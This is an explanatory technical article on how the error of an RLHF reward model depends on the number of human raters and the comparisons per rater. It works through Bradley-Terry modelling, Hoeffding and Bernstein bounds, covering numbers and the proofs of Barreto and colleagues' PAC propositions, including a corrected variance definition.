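# How the error of a learned reward model depends on the number of comparisons and the number of human raters

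## Learning a reward model from people's comparisons

A reward model is a function that scores a response to a prompt. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers of language models fit the reward model to these choices so that preferred responses get higher scores. Developers then use the scores to train the language model. How far they can trust the scores depends partly on the number of comparisons and the number of people who made them. Adding comparisons from the same people is not equivalent to adding people, because one person's answers resemble each other. Below, a *rater* is a person whose choices are in the training data, and a *user* is any person in the population that the reward model should serve, whether or not they gave training data.

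Developers usually learn a reward model from people's comparisons as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Third, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human comparisons matter most for qualities no program can check, such as tone and style. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as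 Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### From one choice to a score

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. With a made-up number for the rater, the record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rater | no. 17 |
| Prompt | Do you know who the South African president is? |
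| Response A (Flan-T5-XXL) | Jacob Zuma |
| Response B (GPT-4) | Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with advice to check recent sources |
| Choice | B |

The record contains a choice and no score. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to this prompt, then

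P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Suppose a reward model scores response B at 1.8 and response A at 0.8. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks B is 0.73. Scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

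Developers grade the prediction with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Rater 17 chose B, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater had chosen A, the loss would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31. A model that always predicts 0.5 always has a loss of 0.69, which makes 0.69 a useful baseline for guessing at random. Confident mistakes produce much larger losses. For example, the loss is 4.6 if the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.01.

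### Training loss, population loss and PAC bounds

The training loss is the average loss over all the collected comparisons. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest training loss from a set of candidates. For a neural network, the candidates are all possible settings of its parameters, and the training algorithm searches among them.

The developer wants a low population loss, which is the expected loss on a new comparison by a randomly drawn user. Nobody can compute this loss, because it averages over people and prompts outside the data, so the developer uses the training loss as an estimate. That estimate can be poor. A large enough model could overfit by memorising every recorded choice, which would bring its training loss close to zero, and still predict new comparisons no better than chance. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014)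 explains that choosing from a narrower set of candidate models gives more protection against overfitting, but that the set may then contain no good model.

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound typically has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training loss and population loss is at most ε". The accuracy is ε (the "approximately"), and δ is the permitted chance of failure (the "probably"). The probability is over the draw of the data, so if someone repeated the whole collection many times with fresh people and fresh prompts, then for δ = 0.05 the gap would stay within ε in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions. Some allowance for failure is unavoidable because a sample can be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of an island where 70 per cent of the papayas are tasty, but a visitor happens to taste only bad ones. A larger sample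 makes this less likely, but no method can rule it out.

A statement of this kind gives only an upper limit on the gap, and the actual gap may be much smaller. A small gap also doesn't mean that the model predicts well, because it may do equally badly on the training data and on everyone else.

For independent examples, a textbook result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the numbers. Take a model fixed before anyone collects the data, a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, and k independent comparisons. The chance that the gap exceeds ε is then at most 2·exp(−2kε²). With k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives ε = 0.014. Quadrupling the data halves it. (A model that training picks out *because* of its low training loss needs a stronger guarantee, one that covers all the candidates at once.)

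### Why 10,000 comparisons from 10 people are fewer than they look

Independence here means that each example is drawn without being affected by the others. Preference data are rarely collected that way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a more realistic scheme. It samples m people at random from the population, draws n prompts for each person and two responses to each prompt, and records which response the person chooses. This gives k = mn comparisons in total. Different raters' answers are independent of one another, but the n answers from one rater all depend on that person's tastes and habits.

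Suppose half of all users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and a reward model favours long answers. The developer hires 10 raters and collects 1,000 comparisons from each. The chance that 7 or more of them prefer long answers is about 17 per cent. When that happens, the training loss considerably understates the model's loss on users' comparisons, and another 1,000 comparisons from each of the same raters will not reduce the error. If 10,000 different people had each made one comparison, a 70 per cent majority for either length would practically never occur.

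When answers cluster by person, a fixed model's training loss still equals the population loss on average over many repetitions of the collection, but in any single collection it can be much further off than if the answers were independent. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at 0.014 if all 10,000 comparisons are independent. If all of a rater's comparisons produced the same loss, the records would contain only 10 independent numbers, and the bound would rise to 0.43. Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes, because their answers vary from prompt to prompt and many of their preferences are ones that most people share.

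For this kind of data, Barreto and colleagues proved a PAC bound that depends on both the number of raters and the number of comparisons. If the number of raters stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows, the bound on the gap approaches a constant above zero. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters grows, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes an earlier and narrower version of the problem. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of 9 responses yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if each were a separate example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Validation results were much better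 when they kept all the pairs from one prompt together as one unit in training. Treating one person's answers to unrelated prompts as independent is the same mistake, although those answers are less closely related than pairs from a single ranking.

Even the number of raters may overstate how much independent information a dataset contains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions, so different raters' answers may be correlated too. The usual measure of this correlation is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. According to the same paper, nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters. The scheme of Barreto and colleagues assumes that people enter the data independently, which may not be true of a workforce from one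 contractor.

### Models that ignore the person and models that do not

A rater-blind model takes only the prompt and the two responses as inputs, so it gives everyone the same prediction. A rater-aware model also takes account of who is asking, so the developer must keep a rater number on each training record, though the number need not identify the person by name. Rater-blind models are the norm. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, describes the standard practice as pooling everyone's preferences and dropping the annotator's identity, so that the model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Liu and colleagues trace this to the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model, which has one score per response and so assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences.

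Barreto and colleagues use a subjective question with two possible answers to illustrate the drawback of a system that cannot tell users apart. Of the target audience, 51 per cent prefer the first answer and 49 per cent the second. If the system always gives the first answer, the same 49 per cent of people are dissatisfied every time. If it gives each answer in proportion to its share of the votes, everyone is dissatisfied about half the time. The second policy is fairer in a sense, but it satisfies people in only 50.02 per cent of cases, against 51 per cent for the first.

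Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best rater-blind model for this question gives the two answers scores that differ by ln(51/49), or 0.04. The scores are almost tied, so the loss is almost the same as a coin flip's 0.69, although every person in the example may have a firm preference. More data cannot lower this loss. With a million raters, the training loss would match the population loss almost exactly, but both would still be 0.69. A PAC bound on the gap between these losses does not limit this second kind of error, which comes from the set of candidate models and which a developer can reduce only by widening that set.

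How much a rater-aware model can gain depends on whether the 51 per cent comes from users who disagree with each other or from users who are each undecided. Barreto and colleagues describe the choice as a game in which the player picks an answer and then learns which user will judge it. Letting the player see the user first can never lower the expected score. If every user has a firm preference, the score rises from 0.51 to 1. If each user would instead pick the first answer 51 per cent of the time, the score stays at 0.51 and a rater-aware model gains nothing. The votes also don't measure how strongly people feel, so the answer with 51 per cent need not have the higher average utility, which is the mean of how much each user values it.

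### Seen raters and new users

A developer can test a reward model on new comparisons by raters in the training data, which measures generalisation to seen raters, or on comparisons by people outside it, which measures generalisation to new users. A rater-aware model can do well on the first test and poorly on the second, because what it learned about individual raters may not apply to anyone else. To predict a new user's individual preferences, it needs some information about them, such as a few of their own comparisons.

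Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement of this difference by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the held-out group. The drop of 2.8 points is small, but OpenAI had picked these contractors with a screening test, so the held-out group probably resembled the others more than a random set of users would. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reported less reassuring results for language-understanding datasets whose annotators write the examples themselves. Models did better when their input included the annotator's identity, and they did not generalise to examples by annotators absent from the training data. The effect could well be weaker in preference data, because writing varies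 more from person to person than choices between two texts do.

Barreto and colleagues write that current rater-blind practice achieves neither kind of generalisation. This holds in their sense, which requires predicting each person's own preferences, because a single average prediction cannot do that once people disagree. The claim is too strong if generalisation just means predicting better than chance, as the 69.6 per cent shows. Their bound concerns new users, because its population loss averages over everyone the model should serve, and the raters are only a sample of those people.

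## Proof: the bound for one fixed reward model

The simplest version of the bound applies to a single reward model that the developer fixed before drawing the raters. This is the case when a developer tests a finished model on comparisons by new raters. The loss on those test comparisons then replaces the training loss in everything below.

Barreto and colleagues state the result as Proposition 1 of their paper. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and m raters judge n pairs each. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the training loss and the population loss is at most

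ε = 1/(3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V_w/n + V_b) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_w, the within-rater variance, is how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same person, averaged over people. V_b, the between-rater variance, is how much the average loss varies from person to person. For δ = 0.05, g is 3.69. The number of comparisons per rater appears only under V_w, so extra answers from the same people do not reduce the V_b term, while adding raters reduces both terms.

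Both variances depend on the reward model as well as the raters. A model that always predicts 0.5 has the same loss on every comparison, so V_w and V_b are zero even if the raters disagree about every comparison.

### What the proof assumes about the data

The proof needs four things to be true of the collection:

- The developer draws the m raters independently from the population that the reward model should serve. The draws are with replacement, so the same person can come up twice, but in a large population this almost never happens.
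- Each rater gets a fresh random draw of prompts and responses. The prompts may depend on the person, so a programmer can ask about code and a student about essays. V_b therefore includes differences in what people ask as well as differences in taste.
- For any one rater, the n comparisons are independent of each other. The rater's choice can itself be partly random, so the same person may answer differently on seeing the same pair again.
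- Every rater judges the same number of pairs.

The model may be rater-blind or rater-aware. A rater-aware model must produce a prediction for anyone the developer might draw.

### From k comparisons to m averages

The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, since −ln p grows indefinitely as p approaches zero. The proof's inequalities require a bounded loss, so Barreto and colleagues cap it and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The argument works with any cap. The examples below cap the loss at 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, and divide every loss by 4.6. A 50/50 prediction's loss of 0.69 then becomes 0.15. Capping understates the loss from very confident mistakes. If a model gives the rater's choice a probability of one in a million, its loss before rescaling is capped at 4.6 instead of 13.8.

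Let A_i be the average loss over rater i's n comparisons. Because all raters judge the same number of pairs, the training loss is the unweighted average of A_1, …, A_m. The expected value of each A_i is the population loss, and different raters' averages are independent. We can therefore work with m independent numbers instead of k related ones, and similarity among one rater's answers affects only how much each A_i varies.

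Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the m averages, limits the gap to √(g/(2m)), which is 0.136 for 100 raters. This bound does not depend on n, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values, and the average of 1,000 losses can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, just as a single loss can. But the average usually varies much less than a single loss, so the proof has to use the variance of A_i to get a bound that tightens as n grows.

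### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into two parts when the data come in groups. One part is the average variance inside the groups, and the other is the variance of the group means. Here each group is a person. Once the rater is known, A_i is an average of n independent losses, so its variance is the variance of a single loss for that rater divided by n. Averaging over raters gives V_w/n. The expected value of A_i for a known rater is that person's own average loss, which does not depend on n, and its variance across people is V_b. Hence

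v = variance of A_i = V_w/n + V_b.

The formula is exact for every n, including n = 1, so the proof does not need the law of large numbers, which Barreto and colleagues also cite for this step.

The earlier example of users evenly divided between long and short answers illustrates the split. Suppose first that the model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.73 in every comparison and that people always follow their taste. On the original scale, the loss is then 0.31 on every comparison by someone who likes long answers and 1.31 on every comparison by someone who likes short ones. The loss is the same on all of one person's comparisons, so V_w = 0, and V_b = 0.25.

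Now suppose that people follow their taste in only 80 per cent of comparisons. The average losses of the two groups move closer together, to 0.51 and 1.11. V_b falls to 0.09 and V_w rises to 0.16, so the total is still 0.25. If each rater makes only one comparison, the two populations are equally hard to sample. With many comparisons per rater, the second population is much easier to sample, because averaging removes most of V_w. Rescaling the loss divides each variance by 4.6², or about 21, so the first population's V_b of 0.25 becomes 0.012.

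### Bernstein's inequality and the quadratic

What remains is to turn the variance v into a limit on the gap. Bernstein's inequality does this, and its proof is short enough to give in full. Let X be A_i minus the population loss. X has mean 0 and variance v, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Choose a number λ between 0 and 3 and expand e^(λX) as a power series:

- The term in X has mean zero.
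- For every power j ≥ 2, X^j is never larger than X², so its mean is at most v.
- The factorial j! is at least 2·3^(j−2), so the terms shrink at least as fast as a geometric series.

Adding up the series gives

E[e^(λX)] ≤ 1 + λ²v / (2(1 − λ/3)) ≤ exp( λ²v / (2(1 − λ/3)) ).

Because the raters are independent, the expected value of the product of m such exponentials is the product of their expected values. This is where the proof would break down if the raters influenced each other. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its mean, and here it gives

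P(training loss − population loss > ε) ≤ exp( −mλε + mλ²v / (2(1 − λ/3)) ).

Setting λ = ε/(v + ε/3) simplifies the right-hand side to exp(−mε²/(2v + 2ε/3)). The same argument with −X covers a training loss that is too low. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(|gap| > ε) ≤ 2·exp( −mε² / (2v + 2ε/3) ).

The last step is to find the ε for which the right-hand side equals δ. Taking logarithms gives g = mε²/(2v + 2ε/3), which is a quadratic equation:

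mε² − (2/3)·g·ε − 2·g·v = 0.

Its larger root is (1/(3m))·[g + √(g² + 18gmv)]. Substituting V_w/n + V_b for v gives Proposition 1.

### A worked example

In the table, δ = 0.05, V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01, and the developer pays for 10,000 comparisons, except in the last row, where the number of comparisons is unlimited. The variances are only illustrative, but a V_b of 0.01 means strong disagreement, since it is close to the value of 0.012 for the population that always chooses by length.

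| Raters (m) | Comparisons per rater (n) | Variance of a rater's average (v) | Bound on the gap (ε) | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0140 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.273 | 0.062 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Multiplying a bound by 4.6 converts it back to ordinary log loss. For 100 raters with 100 comparisons each, the bound of 0.043 becomes 0.20. If the developer measured a loss of 0.50 on these data, then by the proposition, the population loss would be between about 0.30 and 0.70. This range includes 0.69, the log loss of a coin flip, so the developer could not rule out that the model predicts users' choices no better than chance. With 10,000 raters and the same number of comparisons each, the range would be 0.47 to 0.53.

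The last column roughly estimates the range of the gap as 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the gap is exactly √(v/m), and the gap is approximately normal when the number of raters is reasonably large, so it stays within this range in about 95 per cent of collections. The bound is about 1.4 times the estimate for 10,000 raters and about twice the estimate for 100. It is wider because it must hold for any number of raters and for every population with these variances, including very skewed ones. The normal approximation is not guaranteed to hold in all these cases, and it is least reliable in the row with 10 raters.

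### How the bound changes with m and with n

The formula is easier to read with the square root taken apart. The bound always lies between

√(2gv/m) + g/(3m) and √(2gv/m) + 2g/(3m).

The term √(2gv/m) reflects the variance and falls as 1/√m. The remainder reflects the range of the loss and falls faster, as 1/m. With many raters the variance term dominates, so halving the bound requires about four times as many raters. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 raters with 10 comparisons each lowers the bound from 0.0115 to 0.0054, slightly more than a halving because the range term falls faster.

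With 100 raters, increasing n cannot lower the bound below 0.042. The bound is 0.074 at n = 1, 0.053 at n = 4, 0.047 at n = 10 and 0.043 at n = 100. Most of the improvement comes at small n because, in this example, V_w/n equals V_b at n = 4 and is smaller than V_b for larger n. Having 200 raters make 50 comparisons each would lower the bound to 0.027, with the same total of 10,000 comparisons as 100 raters making 100 each.

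The bound has a floor because, as in the earlier example with 10 raters, more answers from the same people cannot make up for an unrepresentative group. The variance of the gap is exactly V_b/m + V_w/(mn), which cannot fall below V_b/m for fixed m, so some floor would remain under any method of proof.

The same structure appears in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. In *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026) draw clients at random and then data points from each client, as Barreto and colleagues draw raters and then comparisons. Their framework allows further levels, such as clusters of clients. They also assume equal numbers at each level, because otherwise the branches of the hierarchy would contribute to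 the error with different weights.

In one of their examples, all the distributions are Gaussian and the model is the average of all the data points, so the expected gap can be calculated exactly. With two levels, it is approximately proportional to V_b/m + V_w/(mn) in the notation used here, so V_b/m again remains when only n grows. The expected gap falls as 1/m rather than 1/√m in this example because it is an average over repeated collections for a model fitted to the data. For a fixed model, the corresponding average is zero, and Proposition 1 limits how far the gap in a single collection can be from zero.

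### Why one comparison per rater minimises the bound

Suppose the budget fixes the total number of comparisons, k, and the developer can choose how many people to spread them over. Replacing m by k/n in Proposition 1 gives

ε = (1/3) · [ gn/k + √( (gn/k)² + 18·g·(V_w + n·V_b)/k ) ].

Every term that contains n grows with n, so the bound is smallest when n = 1 and m = k, meaning that a different person makes each comparison. Barreto and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

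Like the upper bound, the variance of the gap itself also rises with n when k is fixed and V_b is above zero, since it equals (V_w + n·V_b)/k. A comparison by a new person gives information about that person's tastes and about one more prompt, whereas another comparison by someone already in the data gives information only about the prompt.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision by the design effect, which Filatrella and colleagues trace to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling scheme divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. Here it equals (V_w + n·V_b)/(V_w + V_b), which is 20.8 for 100 comparisons per rater in the worked example. Those 10,000 comparisons from 100 people therefore measure the model's loss about as precisely as one comparison from each of 480 people.

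The bound rises only a little when n is slightly above 1. Taking two comparisons from each of 5,000 people raises it from 0.0062 to 0.0069, and taking four from each of 2,500 raises it to 0.0082. A developer may well prefer one of these designs if recruiting a person costs much more than asking another question. The result applies only to measuring a finished model's loss. Training a model to learn individual tastes may require several answers from the same person.

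### The part of the floor that comes from the proof

Part of the floor is an artefact of the bound. If V_b = 0, every rater has the same average loss. As n grows, each rater's average then settles at the population loss, so the true gap tends to zero even with a handful of raters. The bound instead tends to 2g/(3m), because the square root becomes g. For 100 raters, this limit is 0.025.

A more extreme example is the model that always predicts 0.5. Its training loss equals its population loss even after a single comparison by a single rater, but the formula still gives 0.025 for 100 raters.

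The artefact comes from the term 2ε/3 in Bernstein's inequality. This term depends on the range of X, which the proof leaves at −1 to 1 however large n becomes. An average of a million losses could in theory be 0 or 1, and the proof does not account for how unlikely that is. Other inequalities of this family have the same problem. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives Bennett's inequality, which is related and slightly sharper, in a form that yields √(2gv/m) + g/(3m) here. This would halve the artefact at zero variance but not remove it.

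A different argument removes it when V_b = 0. Given the raters, all k comparisons are independent, and the expected loss on each equals the population loss. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the comparisons directly and bounds the gap by √(g/(2k)). For 100 raters with 100 comparisons each, this bound is 0.014, compared with 0.026 from Proposition 1 with V_w = 0.04. It goes to zero as n grows. Filatrella and colleagues' bound for their Gaussian example also goes to zero in this case, because it has a separate term for each level of sampling.

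In the worked example V_b is 0.01, and the floor for 100 raters is 0.042, of which the variance term contributes 0.027 and the range term 0.015. When the bound is converted to ordinary log loss, the range term grows with the cap, so allowing more extreme losses loosens the bound. With 10,000 raters the range term is only about 0.0001. This artefact therefore matters mainly for collections with a few dozen or a few hundred raters, where it exaggerates the effect of having few raters. It is also why the formula favours n = 1 even when V_b = 0. In that case the variance of the gap is V_w/k for every n, so spreading the comparisons over more people does not help.

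### Replacing the unknown variances

A developer cannot put V_w and V_b into the formula without knowing them, and both are averages over the whole population. Maurer and Pontil point out this limitation of Bennett's inequality and prove a version that replaces the true variance with the variance in the sample. It applies to any independent numbers between 0 and 1 with the same distribution, so the m rater averages qualify. If S² is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most

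√(2·S²·g/m) + 7g/(3(m − 1)).

This guarantee limits only how much worse the model could be than it looks, which is the direction that matters most to a developer. Its range term is at least three and a half times as large as the one in Proposition 1. If the sample variances matched the true ones in the worked example, the limit would be 0.007 for 10,000 raters, 0.019 for 1,000 and 0.115 for 100. At 100 raters this is only slightly better than the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives 0.122 and doesn't require a variance.

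S² estimates V_w/n + V_b as a single quantity, so this method works even with one comparison per rater. Choosing n for a later data collection requires separate estimates of V_w and V_b, which a developer can get only if at least some raters have judged two or more pairs.

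## Proof: the bound for the model that training selects

Proposition 1 covers only a model that the developer fixed before drawing the raters, so it does not apply to the model that training selects. The selected model may have the lowest training loss only because it suits those particular raters.

Selecting between just two candidates can make the training loss too low. Suppose again that half of all users always prefer long answers and half always prefer short ones. One candidate gives the longer answer a probability of 0.73 in every comparison, and the other gives the shorter answer 0.73. Each has a population loss of 0.81 on the original scale. If the developer fixed either one in advance, its training loss would also average 0.81 over repeated collections. But training picks whichever candidate agrees with the majority of the raters. Among 10 raters the majority has 6.2 members on average,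 so the selected candidate's training loss averages 0.69, which is 0.12 below its population loss, however many comparisons each rater makes.

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one matches the comparisons by luck. If 1,000 candidates all predict by coin toss, the chance that at least one gets all 10 comparisons right is 62 per cent.

As Sutherland (2024) explains in the university lecture notes *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, the proof fails where it applies the inequalities, because they need independent losses. The selected model depends on all the data, so its loss on one example depends on all the others. When comparisons are grouped by person, the rater averages A_1, …, A_m are therefore no longer independent. The usual remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at the same time, and therefore for the selected model, however training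 chose it.

### Covering every candidate at once

Suppose first that there are N candidates. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Bernstein's inequality limits each candidate's chance of a gap above ε, so the chance that any candidate has such a gap is at most

2N·exp( −mε² / (2v + 2ε/3) ),

where v is at least as large as V_w/n + V_b for every candidate. Setting this equal to δ gives the same quadratic as before, with g = ln(2N/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). The candidates' failures can be related in any way, because the union bound does not require independence.

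A neural network has too many settings for this to work directly, but many of them are nearly identical, so a smaller group can stand in for them all. For a chosen tolerance α, the covering number N(α) is the size of the smallest group of candidates such that every candidate in the class has a close match in the group. Two candidates are a close match if their losses differ by at most α on every possible comparison by every user, whichever response the user picks. The symbol g_α denotes ln(2N(α)/δ).

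Barreto and colleagues apply the union bound to this smaller group only. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the group has a gap of at most

ε_α = 1/(3m) · [ g_α + √( g_α² + 18·g_α·m·v ) ].

Every candidate outside the group has a match in it. Moving from the candidate to its match changes the population loss and the training loss by at most α each, so the candidate's gap is at most ε_α + 2α.

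### From the gap to the excess loss

The developer mainly wants to know how much worse the selected model is than the best candidate. Let ĉ be the model with the lowest training loss and c* the one with the lowest population loss. Write L for population loss and L_S for training loss. Then

L(ĉ) − L(c*) = [L(ĉ) − L_S(ĉ)] + [L_S(ĉ) − L_S(c*)] + [L_S(c*) − L(c*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because ĉ has the lowest training loss. Each of the other two is at most ε_α + 2α. Adding them gives Proposition 2: with probability at least 1 − δ,

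L(ĉ) ≤ L(c*) + 2·(ε_α + 2α), for the α that makes the right-hand side smallest.

The factor of 2 is larger than necessary. The best candidate c* depends on the population and not on the data, so the last bracket needs only the bound for a fixed model. For a million candidates and 10,000 raters, using that bound would lower the limit on the excess loss from 0.028 to 0.020 at the same confidence level.

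### What a larger class costs

The table shows the limit on the excess loss for δ = 0.05 when no candidate's variances exceed those in the earlier example, V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01. Both designs use 10,000 comparisons. The classes are finite, so α can be zero.

| Candidates | 10,000 raters, 1 comparison each | 100 raters, 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
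| 1 million | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| 1 trillion | 0.038 | 0.47 |

With 10,000 raters, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 0.007 to the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. A bound of 0.028 is equivalent to 0.13 in ordinary log loss. If the best candidate had a log loss of 0.50, the selected one would have at most 0.63, which is better than a coin flip's 0.69. With 100 raters and a million candidates, the bound is 1.3 in ordinary log loss, so it would not rule out a model far worse than guessing. The range term, which is proportional to g/m, causes much of the difference between 100 and 10,000 raters.

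The assumption about the variances matters because v is a maximum over the whole class, including candidates that training would never select. Suppose one of the million candidates makes extremely confident predictions and is wrong half the time. Its capped losses are 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25, which raises the limit for 10,000 raters from 0.028 to 0.060.

The number of candidates is enormous for real networks. Sutherland considers a network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. It has 2^800,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 555 million. With the variances above and one comparison per rater, guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.2 through Proposition 2 would require 9.2 billion raters, more than the number of people alive. Sutherland points out that this count ignores all structure, since it treats two networks as unrelated even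 if they differ by 0.00001 in one parameter.

A cover gives a better bound when the class is simple. One example is a linear model with 10 weights, where the difference between two scores is the dot product of a weight vector of length at most 5 and an input vector of length at most 1. By a lemma in Sutherland's notes, (3B/η)^d points are enough to come within η of every point in a d-dimensional ball of radius B. Moving the weights by η changes the log loss by at most η, and the rescaled loss by at most η/4.6. A cover with tolerance α = 0.001 therefore needs at most about 10^35 models. For 10,000 raters with one comparison each, the limit on the excess loss is then 0.068. A tolerance of 0.01 raises it to 0.094 because the α terms grow, and a tolerance of 0.0001 raises it to 0.074 because the cover grows. With 1,000 weights, the best tolerance gives a limit of 0.97, close to the maximum possible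 loss of 1.

### The general limit on the covering number

Proposition 3 limits the covering number of any class by

N(α) ≤ (1/α)^(|H||X||Y|²),

where |H| is the number of users in the population, |X| the number of possible prompts and |Y| the number of possible responses. The exponent counts every combination of a user, a prompt and an ordered pair of responses. The proof places a grid of roughly 1/α values on the loss for each combination and counts the ways to fill in the whole table.

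This limit is useless even in a tiny world. With 10 users, 10 prompts and 5 responses, the exponent is 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500. For 10,000 raters with one comparison each (the same user can come up many times), the best tolerance is about 0.09 and the limit on the excess loss is about 1.4. A loss between 0 and 1 can never have an excess above 1, so the limit rules nothing out. It is this loose because it allows an unrelated prediction for every combination of user, prompt and two responses, while the data contain an average of only four comparisons per combination. In a realistic population the exponent is vastly larger.

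The proof also has a small gap. The cover must consist of candidates in the class, but a model built from grid values may lie outside the class. Choosing a candidate close to each grid model, wherever one exists, fixes this but replaces 1/α by 2/α. The limit in the example then becomes 1.6. Proposition 2 does not depend on Proposition 3, so a better covering number for a particular class can replace the one from Proposition 3.

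### Which variance belongs in the bound

The main text and the appendix of Barreto and colleagues' paper define the variance in Proposition 2 differently. The main text takes the candidate with the largest V_w + V_b, the variance of its loss on a single comparison, and puts that candidate's V_w and V_b into the formula. The proof in the appendix uses the largest value of V_w/n + V_b, the variance of a rater's average loss. The two definitions agree when n = 1, but for larger n the maxima can come from different candidates, and Proposition 2 as stated in the main text can then be false.

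Suppose everyone chooses by length, some preferring long answers and some short ones. Candidate A predicts from formality, which is unrelated to anyone's choices, so it is right about half the time for each person, with V_w = 0.05 and V_b = 0. Candidate B predicts that everyone prefers long answers, with V_w = 0 and V_b = 0.04. A has the larger variance on a single comparison, so the main text would use A's variances. But with 1,000 comparisons per rater, the variance of a rater's average is 0.00005 for A and still 0.04 for B.

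With 10,000 raters, the main text's formula limits the excess loss to 0.0008 with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose B's population loss is 0.001 higher than A's. The difference between their training losses has a standard deviation of 0.002, so training picks B in about 31 per cent of collections, more than the 5 per cent the formula allows.

The repaired form of Proposition 2 uses

v = the largest value of V_w/n + V_b over all candidates,

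with both variances taken from the same candidate. This is what the proof supports. In the example it gives a limit of 0.012 instead of 0.0008. The advice to collect one comparison per rater survives the repair: for a fixed total k, the ratio v/m is the largest value of (V_w + n·V_b)/k, which never falls as n grows.

### Proposition 4: logistic regression

Covering numbers are only one way to measure the size of a class. Proposition 4 uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Give each rater a random sign σ_i, either +1 or −1. For every draw of signs, find the candidate whose rater averages A_i line up with them best. The complexity is

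R = expected value of the largest (1/m)·(σ_1·A_1 + … + σ_m·A_m) over all candidates.

A single fixed model has R = 0, because positive and negative signs are equally likely. A class that could produce any pattern of losses would have a large R.

The proposition applies to logistic regression on concatenated embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a person. Here the model joins the embeddings of the user, the prompt and the two responses into one input vector of length at most 1, multiplies it by a weight vector of length at most W, and turns the result into a probability with σ. With g = ln(6/δ), the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

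L(ĉ) ≤ L(c*) + 2W/√m + 3·√(g/(2m)) + 1/(3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V_w/n + V_b) ) ],

where V_w and V_b now belong to the best candidate c* alone.

The proof treats each rater as one unit:

- Replacing one rater, along with all n of that person's comparisons, changes any candidate's training loss by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities other than averages, then keeps the largest gap in the class close to its expected value. This step and a similar one for R give the term 3·√(g/(2m)).
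- The expected largest gap is at most 2R. To see why, imagine a second group of m raters whose average loss stands in for the population loss. Exchanging a rater in one group for a rater in the other does not change the probabilities, so random signs can decide each exchange.
- The log loss never changes faster than the score, so removing it from the calculation cannot lower the complexity. This leaves a linear function of the input vectors.
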